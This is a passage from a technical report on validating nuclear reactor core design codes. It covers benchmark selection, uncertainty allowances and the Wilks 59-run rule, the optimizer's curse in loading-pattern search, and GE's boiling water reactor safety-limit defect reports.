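The fresh lattice doesn't test the plutonium data at all, so it stops looking acceptable when those data become more uncertain. Similarity therefore depends on how well physicists know the data as well as on the two designs.

A high *c<sub>k</sub>* does not show that the diffusion equation works beside a control rod or that the analyst prepared the input properly. It also applies only to *k*. The power of the hottest fuel rod has its own sensitivities, so a benchmark that suits *k* may not suit rod power. Analysts still need to compare the designs' geometry and operating conditions directly.

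### Choosing benchmarks the designer hasn't optimized against

If a team keeps changing its code, options or score until the benchmarks look good, those benchmarks stop being a fair test. The danger is greater for machine-learned models, such as those that predict critical heat flux, because training fits them to data automatically. The following procedure would reduce the risk for a code that serves a search tool:

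1. The team lists every quantity that the search scores or limits, and finds benchmarks for each. A good boron result can't stand in for a missing test of rod power.
2. The team runs a trial search and examines the best patterns. It looks for benchmarks with similar sensitivities, absorbers, burnup and neighbouring assemblies, and records any feature for which none exists.
3. Someone outside the team divides the benchmarks into a set for development and a set to hold back. This person keeps each experiment or reactor cycle whole, because measurements from the same core share errors.
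4. The same person checks the reference values, their uncertainties and the list of corrections.
5. The team freezes the code, the data library and the input rules. It writes down what will count as a pass, including the largest acceptable error in any region as well as the average.
6. The team submits its predictions, together with the number of earlier attempts, before it sees the measurements.
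7. Once the team has seen the answers, the case moves to the development set. If the team then changes the code to improve the result, it needs a new case to test the change.

A published benchmark has limited value as a held-out test, because its answers are in a handbook and the developers may have used it years ago. Utilities' unpublished records of past cycles make better tests. Predicting the next startup, as at Watts Bar 2, is better still, because nobody can tune a code to measurements that haven't been made yet.

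## Setting margins for a design chosen by search

Benchmarks show how far a code's predictions tend to be from measured values. Before using a prediction in a safety analysis, the designer makes it more pessimistic by a margin that should cover most of these errors. Analysts usually estimate the margin from ordinary comparisons between prediction and measurement. But a search tool returns the core with the best predicted score among thousands, and part of that score may be prediction error.

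### How code error becomes an allowance

The Virginia Electric and Power Company, or Vepco (1981), derived allowances for reloads at its Surry and North Anna plants. For the local peaking factor *F*<sub>Q</sub>, it compared predictions with 31 flux maps from three completed cycles. At each position with a detector reading, it worked out the percentage difference between the measured value *M* and the predicted value *P*:

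$$X = 100\,\frac{M - P}{M}$$

A positive *X* means the code predicted too little power. Vepco then added *K* standard deviations to the average difference, as Duke later did, and chose *K* (about 1.7 here) to give 95 percent coverage at 95 percent confidence.

| Cycle | Comparisons | Average difference | Standard deviation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna 1, cycle 1 | 2,822 | 0.49% | 3.81% | 1.069 |
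| Surry 1, cycle 5 | 1,647 | 1.09% | 3.59% | 1.072 |
| Surry 2, cycle 4 | 1,724 | 1.11% | 3.58% | 1.072 |

Vepco rounded up to 1.075, so a predicted *F*<sub>Q</sub> of 1.80 enters the safety analysis as 1.935. Its other allowances are of similar size, but some have a weaker basis:

| Quantity | Allowance | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rod peaking factor, *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> | × 1.05 | Measured power maps |
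| Core-average axial peak | × 1.08 | Measured power maps |
| Boron concentration | ± 50 ppm | Startup measurements |
| Strength of a control rod group | ± 10% | Startup measurements |
| Effect of fuel temperature on reactivity | ± 10% | Engineering judgment |
| Fraction of neutrons that fission releases late | ± 5% | Engineering judgment |

Some of Vepco's choices made the *F*<sub>Q</sub> allowance more cautious. Vepco left measurement error in the standard deviation and compared values midway between the spacer grids, where the code usually predicted too little power. Other choices probably made the code look more accurate than it would be in a real forecast. Vepco left out one North Anna cycle because the power had tilted to one side. When the predicted balance between the top and bottom of the core was off by about 3 percent or more, analysts refined the core's operating history and recalculated,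 which a designer can't do for a cycle that hasn't run yet. The program that turned detector readings into "measured" peaks also took its rod powers from PDQ07, the code behind the prediction, so an error in those powers would largely cancel when the two were compared.

A 95 percent allowance also does not rule out large errors. In one startup map at Surry 1, the measured value at one position was 18 percent above the prediction.

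### Pessimistic models and realistic ones

Accident analysts cannot collect 2,822 measurements of a reactor losing its coolant, so they need another source for their allowances. They can use pessimistic assumptions, or they can use realistic ones and calculate the uncertainty. IAEA's *Incorporation of advanced accident analysis methodology into safety analysis reports* (2003) calls the pessimistic assumptions "conservative" and the realistic ones "best estimate". The codes of the 1960s and 1970s were conservative because engineers understood the physics poorly and had small, slow computers.

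The two approaches have to pass different tests. A conservative analysis produces one pessimistic number *Y*<sub>C</sub>, which must be below the limit *L*. A best-estimate analysis produces a distribution of results, and most of it must lie below the limit:

$$Y_C < L \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(Y < L) \ge 0.95$$

Regulators usually ask for 95 percent confidence in the second statement too, because analysts estimate the probability from a limited number of runs. In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) warns that the conservative approach of setting every input to its worst value usually gives the worst result, but sometimes doesn't in a strongly nonlinear code.

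Conservative assumptions can add a large margin. Appendix K, for instance, requires analysts to use 1.2 times the standard value for the heat that fuel produces after shutdown. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early study that removed selected Appendix K assumptions one at a time. Together, those assumptions had added about 700°F to the calculated peak fuel-tube temperature later in the accident, when water refills the core.

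Boyack and colleagues list what utilities could gain from recovering that margin, including higher power, longer cycles and loading patterns that leak fewer neutrons. Search tools look for these same things, so some of the recovered margin is likely to go into more aggressive cores. A calculated uncertainty covers only the sources of error that analysts included, so replacing the old, crude pessimism with one may remove protection against errors nobody had thought of.

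### The CSAU method

The NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to support the NRC's 1988 rule allowing realistic analysis. The method has 14 steps in three groups. The first two groups resemble the stages of Regulatory Guide 1.203. Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) point out in *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* that the guide follows the same principles as CSAU. In these groups, analysts rank the important phenomena, freeze the code and compare it with experiments of different sizes, dividing each test rig into blocks in the same way as the plant. They use the differences between the code's results and the experiments to set a range for each uncertain parameter. In the third group, they vary those parameters in the plant calculation, combine the effects and add separate allowances for known faults.

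Boyack and colleagues demonstrated the method on a large pipe break in a Westinghouse PWR, using a code called TRAC. They varied seven parameters, including the peaking factor and the heat conductivity of the fuel, and obtained 184 calculated peak temperatures. They fitted a simple surrogate to these points and sampled it 50,000 times. For the last of the accident's three temperature peaks, the result built up like this:

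| Contribution | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,336°F |
| Heat-transfer formula implemented unsafely in the code | +160°F |
| Steam obstructing the flow of water | +106°F |
| Nitrogen dissolved in the water | +18°F |
| Differences within the hottest channel | −14°F |
| Emergency water bypassing the core at full scale | −34°F |
| **Total** | **1,572°F** |

The total is well below the 2,200°F limit. Sampling alone had put the highest temperature at 1,447°F, early in the accident, but adding the separate allowances for known faults in the code moved the peak to the end. Boyack and colleagues observe that better models would remove the two largest allowances.

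The last row shows why the method has to account for scale. TRAC overpredicted how much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel in small test rigs and underpredicted it at full scale, so an allowance based only on the small rigs would have had the wrong sign.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Fitting a surrogate adds its own error. The German safety organization GRS instead ran the full code with randomly drawn inputs and used a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

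Let *q* be the unknown 95th percentile of the calculated temperature. Each random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below *q*. The chance that all *N* runs fall below it is 0.95<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that the hottest run reaches or exceeds *q* is

$$1 - 0.95^N$$

The probability that the highest of *N* results exceeds the 95th percentile is 0.949 at *N* = 58 and 0.951 at *N* = 59. An analyst who makes 59 runs can therefore take the highest result as an upper bound on the 95th percentile with just over 95 percent confidence. The number of runs required does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many inputs are uncertain. Using the second-highest result instead requires 93 runs, and using the third-highest requires 124.

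The drawback of this simplicity is that the bound varies a lot and is often too high. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the highest of 59 runs averages 2.313 standard deviations above it. Mendizábal Sanz considers this an advantage from a regulator's point of view.

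If a core has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of three limits, its chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 15 percent. To cover all the limits together, Mendizábal Sanz divides each result by its limit and keeps the largest ratio from each run. If the largest ratio in 59 runs is below 1, there is 95 percent confidence that the core has at least a 95 percent chance of meeting every limit.

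The runs must be a random sample, and an analyst can undermine this by repeating the set and reporting only the lowest bound. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, warn that repeating the procedure can easily give a higher bound. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of doing so. A design whose 95th percentile is exactly at the limit would pass 4.9 percent of the time with one set of runs, but 14 percent of the time if the analyst made three sets and reported the lowest bound.

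The 59 runs also cover only one core. They vary the inputs around a design that has already been chosen, without correcting for how it was chosen.

### What search does to the allowance

Even if a code is right on average for every candidate, it will tend to be too optimistic about the candidate that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be an estimated value and μ a true value, with higher being better. Call the candidate with the best estimate *a* and the truly best candidate *b*. Then

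$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because no candidate is truly better than *b*, and the second because no candidate has a higher estimate than *a*. Candidate *b* doesn't depend on the estimates, so the last term averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

The effect can be large even with few candidates. If three candidates have the same true value, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten the average is 1.54. Real differences between candidates reduce the bias, but less than "The Optimizer's Curse" originally reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to the original paper's simulation. For three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, the bias is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 first reported.

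For a core, lower peaking is better, so the signs reverse. Suppose that the true peaking factors of the candidates have a spread (standard deviation) of *t*, and that the code adds an independent error of spread *s* to each. If both follow normal distributions, the predictions have a spread of √(*s*² + *t*²). The lowest of *N* predictions lies, on average, *m<sub>N</sub>* of these spreads below the mean, where *m<sub>N</sub>* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. Code error supplies a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the variance in the predictions, and on average it supplies the same fraction of the winner's apparent advantage. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected underprediction:

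$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\; m_N$$

With *s* = 0.01, *t* = 0.02 and 10,000 candidates, *m<sub>N</sub>* is 3.85 and

$$\frac{0.0001}{\sqrt{0.0005}} \times 3.85 = 0.017$$

The usual 95 percent allowance for one core is 1.645*s*, or 0.016. The winner's *average* error is slightly larger, so the allowance fails about half the time.

| Candidates | *m<sub>N</sub>* | Winner's average underprediction | Chance that the allowance is too small |
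|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.007 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.011 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.014 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.017 | 53% |

The search is still worth doing. If the average candidate has a true peaking factor of 1.50, the code predicts about 1.414 for the winner, and the winner's true value is about 1.431. The winner is much better than average, though by less than the code predicts.

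Most reload searches minimize cost and treat peaking as a limit, so the bias comes from keeping only designs that the code predicts will meet the limit. Suppose only one candidate in 1,000 has a predicted peaking factor below the limit. By the same reasoning, if a design's predicted peaking factor is exactly at the limit, the prediction is too low by 0.014 on average. This bias depends on how rare passing designs are, not directly on how many candidates the search tries.

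### Errors that similar cores share

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that the code makes an independent error for every candidate. The code uses the same nuclear data and diffusion equation for all of them, and the candidates often share fuel assemblies. If the data make the code underpredict one core, they probably make it underpredict the next, and an error common to all candidates gives none of them an advantage in the search. Many of the 10,000 candidates are also near-copies of one another, so the effective number of independent candidates is smaller.

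Smith and Winkler expected estimation errors to be positively correlated in practice, and their examples show how this reduces overestimation. In a choice between two equally good options, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, it is overestimated 50 percent of the time, and the average bias disappears.

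If all the candidates in the core example share 80 percent of the error variance, the selection effect falls from 0.017 to about 0.004, and the usual allowance fails about 10 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. But the shared bias remains. If the code underpredicts every candidate by 0.02, the allowance is too small for nearly all of them, however few the tool tries. The 10 percent is also an average over possible codes, while a utility has only one, which may be adequate for every reload or for none.

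A code gives the same error each time it calculates the same core, so the error isn't really random. It depends on the absorbers, the burnup and the neighbouring assemblies, and a search can move towards arrangements where it happens to be favourable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme mathematical example from outside engineering. Its model is accurate on average, but the optimizer moves to a region with little data, where none of the predicted benefit is real. Testing the model on separate data from the same source doesn't help, because those data are sparse in the same region.

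### Little measured evidence

Published measurements don't show how large this effect is in real cores. A direct test would compare the error at the hottest location between cores chosen by search and cores chosen another way, and would record how many candidates each search tried. Utilities have many of the necessary records, since they measure every core they load.

Vepco's data are the nearest substitute, and they are mildly reassuring. Surry 2 used an "out/in" loading strategy and Surry 1 an "in/out" one, but the average errors were 1.11 and 1.09 percent respectively, and the standard deviations were almost identical. So a substantial change in the fuel arrangement did not noticeably change the code's overall accuracy. But that is only two cores, and the statistics pool all monitored positions with above-average power, so they don't show whether the error at the peak was unusually favourable.

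At Ringhals 4, Vattenfall's licensed code reproduced the margins that the search program ROSA had predicted. This suggests that the designs ROSA selected did not depend heavily on errors specific to ROSA, though both codes could still share an error.

The effect is better documented in online experiments, where companies try many versions of a product and keep the ones that appear to work. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that using the same experiment to select a version and to measure its benefit exaggerates the benefit and invalidates the usual confidence intervals. The errors in these experiments come from random sampling of users, so the size of the bias is a poor guide to its size in reactor codes.

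### Testing until something passes

A final check can lose its value in a similar way. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe design 5 percent of the time. A team submits an unsafe design, sees it fail, changes it and tries again. If 20 designs are all unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

This is the formula behind the 59-run rule, in which more runs raise the chance that at least one reveals a bad outcome. Here the same effect reduces safety, because each additional submission makes it more likely that a bad design passes.

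The 64 percent figure assumes that all 20 designs are unsafe. A competent team should also produce some safe ones, which pass far more often. The test may also make the same errors on several designs, in which case repeated submissions give fewer independent chances of passing. Still, a reviewer who sees only the design that passed can't judge the result without knowing how many failed before it.

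### Comparing the remedies

**Larger allowances** are the simplest remedy. In the example with independent errors, restoring the 5 percent failure rate requires an allowance of about 0.032, twice the usual one. This makes the core less economical at every reload, and much of the increase is unnecessary if the errors are mostly shared.

**Shrinking the estimate** is Smith and Winkler's own remedy. They treat the prediction skeptically and pull it towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand:

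$$\text{corrected value} = P + \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,(\text{average} - P)$$

For the winner above, this gives 1.414 + 0.2 × (1.50 − 1.414) = 1.431, which matches its expected true value. The remaining uncertainty needs an allowance of only 0.015. The correction requires a believable average and spread, but not a count of candidates. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get such distributions, and Mudd and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to them. In core design, the average would have to come from candidates sampled before the search began to improve them.

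The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating the value of the option chosen. A regulator needs the estimate, while a utility trying to save fuel cares most about the choice. If the code's predictions are equally uncertain for every candidate, shrinkage doesn't change the candidates' ranking.

**Fresh evaluation** means recalculating the chosen design with a method whose errors played no part in selecting it. The new prediction is then right on average, so the usual allowance works. Rerunning the same code doesn't help because it returns the same answer. A second code helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first code's. If the team feeds the second code's results back into the search, they become part of the score and the bias returns.

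**Penalties for uncertainty** act during the search. Ben-Haim suggests choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet the requirement. For peaking, that means maximizing

$$\frac{\text{limit} - P}{s}$$

With a limit of 1.45, a pattern predicted at 1.436 with an uncertainty of 0.01 scores 1.4, which is its margin to the limit divided by its uncertainty. A pattern predicted at 1.432 with an uncertainty of 0.02 scores only 0.9, even though its predicted value is further below the limit. Unlike Seurin and Shirvan's objective, this score rewards extra margin. It works only if the code can give an accurate uncertainty for each candidate, which is hardest for designs unlike those it was validated against.

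**A cap on attempts** is much more useful for final submissions than for the search itself. Cutting the candidates from 10,000 to 100 reduces the winner's average underprediction only from 0.017 to 0.011, and it raises the winner's true peaking factor by 0.024. Allowing two final submissions instead of 20 cuts the chance of passing an unsafe design from 64 percent to at most 10 percent. If a team needs 20 submissions, it can keep the overall chance at 5 percent by tightening the test so that each unsafe design has a 0.26 percent chance of passing. With normally distributed errors, this would raise the allowance from 1.645 to 2.8 standard deviations.

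For a reload, the most worthwhile approach is probably to let the tool search freely, evaluate a short list afresh and fix the number of final submissions in advance. The allowance should still cover the bias that all the candidates share. Only measurements or a sufficiently different code can show how large that bias is.

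## Checking that each design stays within the range of the evidence

An allowance derived from past cores is reliable only if the next core resembles them. Designers usually check this by comparing each new core with a list of the values assumed in the plant's accident analyses. This works well for the quantities on the list. But between 1996 and 2004, General Electric (GE) reported three cases in which a limit or method meant for many boiling water reactors was too lenient for some of them.

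### The reload safety evaluation

A plant's safety report analyses many possible accidents. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Mitsubishi Reload Evaluation Methodology* (2013), written for the company's US-APWR reactor design, covers 23 kinds of event, from a drop in feedwater temperature to the ejection of a control rod. Analysts run the calculations for these events once, with inputs pessimistic enough to cover every core the plant is likely to load. The result is called the reference safety analysis.

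For some accidents, Mitsubishi assumes that the reactor starts 2 percent away from its rated power, with the coolant 4°F from its intended temperature, each in the direction that makes the outcome worse. Some inputs need two bounding values. For instance, weak feedback from warmer water is dangerous when the core heats up, but strong feedback is dangerous when a broken steam line cools it. Mitsubishi sometimes combines values that could never occur together in a real core, so that one analysis covers the whole cycle.

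As long as a new core stays within every bound, the reference analysis still applies. Westinghouse calls this the "bounding analysis concept" and uses it in its reload method. The NRC approved that method in May 1985, seven years after Westinghouse first submitted it (Rahe, 1985, *Transmittal of Approved Versions*).

Here is a short checklist for a PWR, with invented values and allowances of the size that Vepco derived.

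| Quantity | Reference analysis assumes | Calculated for new core | With allowance | Within bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*<sub>Q</sub> | at most 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.97 | Yes |
| *F*<sub>ΔH</sub> | at most 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Reactivity added by an ejected rod | at most 0.65% | 0.55% | 0.61% | Yes |
| Shutdown margin | at least 1.60% | 2.30% | 1.78% | Yes |
| Boron concentration | at most 1,300 ppm | 1,290 ppm | 1,340 ppm | **No** |

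The shutdown margin is the strength of the rods (5.20 percent) minus the reactivity that the core regains when its power falls to zero (2.90 percent), which leaves 2.30 percent. Reducing the rods' strength by a tenth lowers the margin to 1.78 percent.

Boron fails only because of the allowance. A designer who compared the code's raw prediction with the bound would have passed this core.

The next step is to find out which accidents depend on the failing quantity. Mitsubishi's report includes tables that match each input to the accidents it affects. One accident that depends on boron is accidental dilution, in which pure water enters the coolant and gradually removes the absorber. Operators have to stop the flow before the core uses up its shutdown margin. If water enters at a rate *w* and mixes with a mass *M* of coolant, the concentration falls exponentially from its starting value *C*<sub>0</sub>.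 The time until it has dropped by an amount Δ is

$$t = \frac{M}{w}\,\ln\frac{C_0}{C_0-\Delta}$$

Suppose that *M*/*w* is 120 minutes and that 1 ppm of boron is worth 0.008 percent in reactivity. A drop of 200 ppm then uses up the assumed shutdown margin of 1.60 percent. The operators have 20.0 minutes if the boron concentration starts at 1,300 ppm. At 1,340 ppm, they have 19.4 minutes, because each tonne of water that leaves takes more boron with it. If they need 15 minutes, the new core is still acceptable for this accident. The analyst must also check how the core responds to warmer water, because more boron makes that response less favourable.

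Mitsubishi Heavy Industries allows a simple estimate like this when a value is only slightly out of bounds or the accident is insensitive to it. If the effect is large or unpredictable, analysts have to repeat the full accident calculation. They would probably have to do so for an ejected rod much stronger than assumed, because the power surge can grow much faster than the rod's strength. If the new results break a safety limit, the designer has to change the core.

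The check also has to be updated when the design changes. Several months may pass between the start of a reload design and the end of its safety evaluation, and the plant's plans may change in that time. Replacing a few failed assemblies with similar ones may barely change the safety inputs, but changing the number and positions of fresh assemblies usually requires much more reanalysis.

### One safety limit for many cores

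Boiling water reactors have a safety limit on the critical power ratio (CPR). This limit is the lowest ratio at which 99.9 percent of the rods in the core should keep effective cooling during the worst expected upset. The plant normally operates at a higher ratio so that the ratio stays above the limit even if that upset happens. For example, if the limit is 1.07 and the upset lowers the ratio by 0.25, every bundle must normally stay at 1.32 or above.

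With perfect predictions, the safety limit could be 1. But a rod with a predicted ratio of 1.05 may still lose its cooling, so the limit must be higher than 1, and how much higher depends on how many rods are close to the lowest ratio. Suppose a core has 50,000 rods, of which 50 are allowed to lose cooling, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.04, and only the rods at the lowest ratio are at risk.

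| Rods at the lowest ratio | Permitted chance for each | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50/500 = 10% | 1 + 1.28 × 0.04 = 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 50/2,000 = 2.5% | 1 + 1.96 × 0.04 = 1.08 |

The core with 2,000 such rods needs a higher limit even though none of its rods is closer to losing cooling than the worst rods in the other core. Designers flatten the power distribution to lower its peak, but flattening also puts more rods near the limit, which cancels some of the margin gained.

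GE used to calculate the safety limit once for each line of fuel, with enough pessimism to cover the expected range of cores. In 1996 its staff calculated the limit for a particular core and found that the generic value might be too low. GE then checked the rest of the fleet. Smith (1996), in *Part 21 Report*, notified the NRC under the defect reporting rule and listed the results for 28 reactors:

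| Limit for the actual core, compared with the licensed limit | Reactors |
|---|---|
| 0.03 higher | 4 |
| 0.02 higher | 3 |
| 0.01 higher | 5 |
| Equal | 7 |
| Lower | 9 |

Two of the 12 values above the licensed limit were preliminary. The licensed limit was 1.07 at 24 of the 28 reactors, while the calculated limits ranged from 1.02 at Quad Cities 1 to 1.10 at four other reactors. The licensed limit was only 0.003 too low on average across all 28 reactors, but it was a poor estimate for many of the individual cores.

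Smith does not identify what made the 12 cores different, mentioning only "some actual core and fuel designs". PSEG Nuclear, the operator of Hope Creek in New Jersey, later explained in its *Supplement to Request for Change to Technical Specifications* (2004) that the result of this type of calculation depends mainly on how evenly the bundles share the thermal load and how evenly the rods within a bundle do. The 12 cores may therefore have spread the load more evenly than the ones GE had used to set the generic limit. None of these documents attributes the difference to a search tool. A tool that rewards low peaks would tend to produce designs with a more even load, but so would a skilled engineer.

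GE advised the affected utilities to raise their operating limits immediately. It also committed to making a cycle-specific check a routine part of *GESTAR II*, its standard reload application, which includes a standard form for a supplemental licensing report.

GE also argued that excessive caution was part of the problem. Its new calculations used the actual power distributions but kept the old, pessimistic uncertainties. In selected analyses, realistic uncertainties brought the result back within the generic limit. GE's argument is plausible, and it would mean that pessimistic assumptions about measurement and modelling errors had compensated for an unrepresentative power distribution. But the "selected analyses" did not necessarily cover all 12 reactors, and the NRC had not yet approved the smaller uncertainties.

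GE's sensible plan was for plants to adopt the stricter limits first, while it asked the NRC to review the smaller uncertainties. The NRC accepted them in March 1999, almost three years later. Smith's report means that some plants might have fallen short of the 99.9 percent standard if the worst upset had happened, but it doesn't show that any fuel lost its cooling.

### A stability curve outside its scope

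In a boiling water reactor, the power and the flow of water can oscillate together. More steam in a bundle reduces its power, which then reduces the steam, and under some conditions each swing is larger than the last. Many plants have systems that detect these oscillations and shut the reactor down.

The trip has to come early enough to keep the hottest bundle above its CPR safety limit. To find the right setting, GE used generic curves, published in 1996, that relate the size of the oscillation to the fraction of the CPR that the bundle loses. If the curve is a straight line with slope *S*, an oscillation of size *h* lowers an initial ratio *R*<sub>0</sub> to *R*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *Sh*). The largest acceptable oscillation is therefore

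$$h_{\max} = \frac{1}{S}\left(1-\frac{R_{\text{limit}}}{R_0}\right)$$

With an initial ratio of 1.30, a safety limit of 1.08 and an invented slope of 0.45, the reactor must shut down before the oscillation exceeds 0.38. If the true slope for this core is 0.60, an oscillation of that size would lower the ratio to about 1.01, well below the safety limit, and the correct setting would be 0.28.

*Stability Reload Licensing Calculations Using Generic DIVOM Curve* (Post, 2001) reported an error of this kind. The slopes of GE's curves were not conservative for cores with high power-to-flow ratios, where each kilogram of water had to carry away more heat. The important ratio was that of the most heavily loaded bundle when different parts of the core oscillated against each other, and the core average when the whole core oscillated together.

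The cause is clearer than in 1996. Post says the curves might not be conservative for "current plant operating conditions", and that GE was developing new ones for conditions "more limiting" than those its 1996 report had covered. So plants were using the curves for cores and fuel outside the curves' original scope. Post doesn't explain why the ratios were higher.

GE confirmed the defect at Hatch 1 and 2 in Georgia. The plants' operator declared the trip systems inoperable, which triggered other safety requirements in their operating rules. GE recommended leaving such systems switched on because a late trip still gives some protection.

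GE also worked out the limits of the old curves and gave utilities a "figure of merit", a number they could calculate to check whether a curve applied to their core. This was a proper range check, but it came almost five years after the curves. GE planned to add the choice of curve to its reload procedure so that analysts would make this check for every new core.

### The wrong operating point

By 2004, GE and its fuel company, Global Nuclear Fuel, were calculating a separate CPR safety limit for each cycle. They calculated it at full power and full water flow, with the control rods in the most limiting pattern they could find for those conditions. An approved report had shown that this gave a conservative result.

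But a boiling water reactor can also produce full power at lower flow. Operators vary the flow to control the reactor while moving the rods less often. When Global Nuclear Fuel looked for limiting rod patterns at lower flow, it sometimes found worse ones, with power spread more evenly among the bundles or a less favourable power shape along their height.

GE and Global Nuclear Fuel reported the problem in August 2004. The safety limit was too low by at least 0.01 at four reactors: Nine Mile Point 1, Fermi 2, FitzPatrick and Cooper. NRC's *Morning Report for September 3, 2004* (2004) also lists 25 reactors with a smaller effect, and FitzPatrick appears in both groups. The approved process had treated one operating condition as the worst, and the reports don't attribute the error to a change in the cores.

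PSEG's calculations for Hope Creek show how a plant dealt with this while its core design was still changing. PSEG had submitted a safety limit for the next cycle in April 2004. The current cycle then ended early, and workers found two fuel defects as they unloaded the core, so the designers had to revise the loading pattern. PSEG reported these results to the NRC in December:

| Loading pattern | Water flow at full power | Calculated safety limit |
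|---|---|---|
| April | 100% | 1.058 |
| April | 76.6% | 1.063 |
| November | 76.6% | 1.056 |
| November | 87% (lowest then allowed) | 1.050 |

Lower flow raised the limit by 0.005 for the April pattern, and the redesign then lowered it by 0.007. All four results fit the proposed value of 1.06 after rounding, so Hope Creek didn't need to change its request. It had also tested a flow well below the one its licence allowed, in case it later wanted to operate at that flow.

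PSEG compared these results with a simple formula that estimates the limit from the flatness of the core and a few other factors. At 76.6 percent flow, the formula differed from the full calculation by about 0.01, which is within Global Nuclear Fuel's tolerance. But it was 0.01 too high for the April pattern and 0.01 too low for the November one, so it predicted that the redesign would lower the limit by 0.027, almost four times the calculated change. Such a formula can reveal a large error, but it's too coarse to confirm shifts as small as those in the 2004 report.

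The limit at Hope Creek also depended on the fuel. It had been 1.10 in the previous cycle, and PSEG attributes most of the decrease to a change in the limiting fuel, from an older type made by another vendor to GE's new GE14. The formulas that predict critical power for the two types had different biases and uncertainties, which together accounted for an expected drop of 0.042.

### A penalty for extrapolation

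Utilities have also deliberately asked to operate outside the range of earlier evidence. American boiling water reactors can raise their power to as much as 120 percent of the original licensed level, and a further extension called MELLLA+ lets them run at this higher power with less water flow. GE had based its estimate of the error in bundle power on measurements of older fuel, with rods in 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 arrays, but the newer bundles had 10 × 10 arrays and some shorter rods.

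The NRC could have refused permission until GE had data for the new conditions, or accepted the old uncertainties on trust. It chose to approve the methods with an addition to the CPR safety limit, as NRC's *Safety Evaluation of Supplement 2 to NEDC-33173P* explains:

| Reason for the addition | Higher power | Higher power with MELLLA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the power of a bundle may be larger | 0.01 | 0.01 |
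| Error in the power of a rod within its bundle may be larger | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Low flow leaves less margin and may increase both errors | none | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.02** | **0.03** |

If an addition of 0.03 raises the lowest ratio allowed in normal operation from 1.38 to 1.41, the limiting bundle must produce about 2 percent less power unless the plant finds margin elsewhere. GE and its customers therefore had a reason to pay for better measurements.

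#### What the gamma scans measured

GE had promised to provide those measurements by gamma scanning. Fission produces barium-140, which decays to lanthanum-140, which emits a distinctive gamma ray. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days, so after shutdown the strength of this signal shows where fission took place in the last few weeks of the cycle. Unlike the detectors inside the core, a gamma scan can measure individual bundles or rods.

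One set of scans came from the Cofrentes plant in Spain, whose core was a demanding test because it mixed fuel from different vendors. Technicians scanned bundles after two cycles, at 25 heights and all four corners. In the second cycle, the plant ran at 112 percent of its original power. Its power density was 58.6 kilowatts per litre, close to that of American plants running at 120 percent of their original power.

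The other scans measured individual rods in two GE14 bundles from FitzPatrick in New York, with burnups of about 20 and 40 gigawatt-days per tonne. FitzPatrick ran at only 104 percent of its original power, but these bundles had operated under unusually demanding conditions.

The NRC's reviewers didn't accept a general claim that the two plants resembled the American ones. They compared four quantities with the range at plants already running at higher power:

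| Quantity | Cofrentes, second cycle | FitzPatrick |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bundle power | Consistent, slightly higher for one fuel type | Typical, but below the highest values |
| Highest bundle power-to-flow ratio | Consistent | Consistent, but slightly below the highest values |
| Share of steam at the top of the bundle | Consistent | Slightly lower |
| Highest power per length of rod | Within the range | Consistent |

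The FitzPatrick bundles were found to be representative of higher-power operation but not to bound it. Representative data show how a code behaves in conditions like the intended ones, but only bounding data include the most extreme conditions the plant might reach.

The codes' errors stayed within the uncertainties that GE had assumed, with no important trend as power, burnup or steam content changed. But the evidence was limited, because each Cofrentes campaign supplied only eight complete groups of four bundles. The first campaign gave a slightly larger error than the older measurements, but the NRC judged eight groups too few to show a real increase. GE combined those eight groups with 50 from much older scans at Hatch, which could have hidden a problem specific to the new fuel. The second campaign didn't repeat the increase, and the average of the two campaigns agreed well with the Hatch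 result.

#### How the penalty changed

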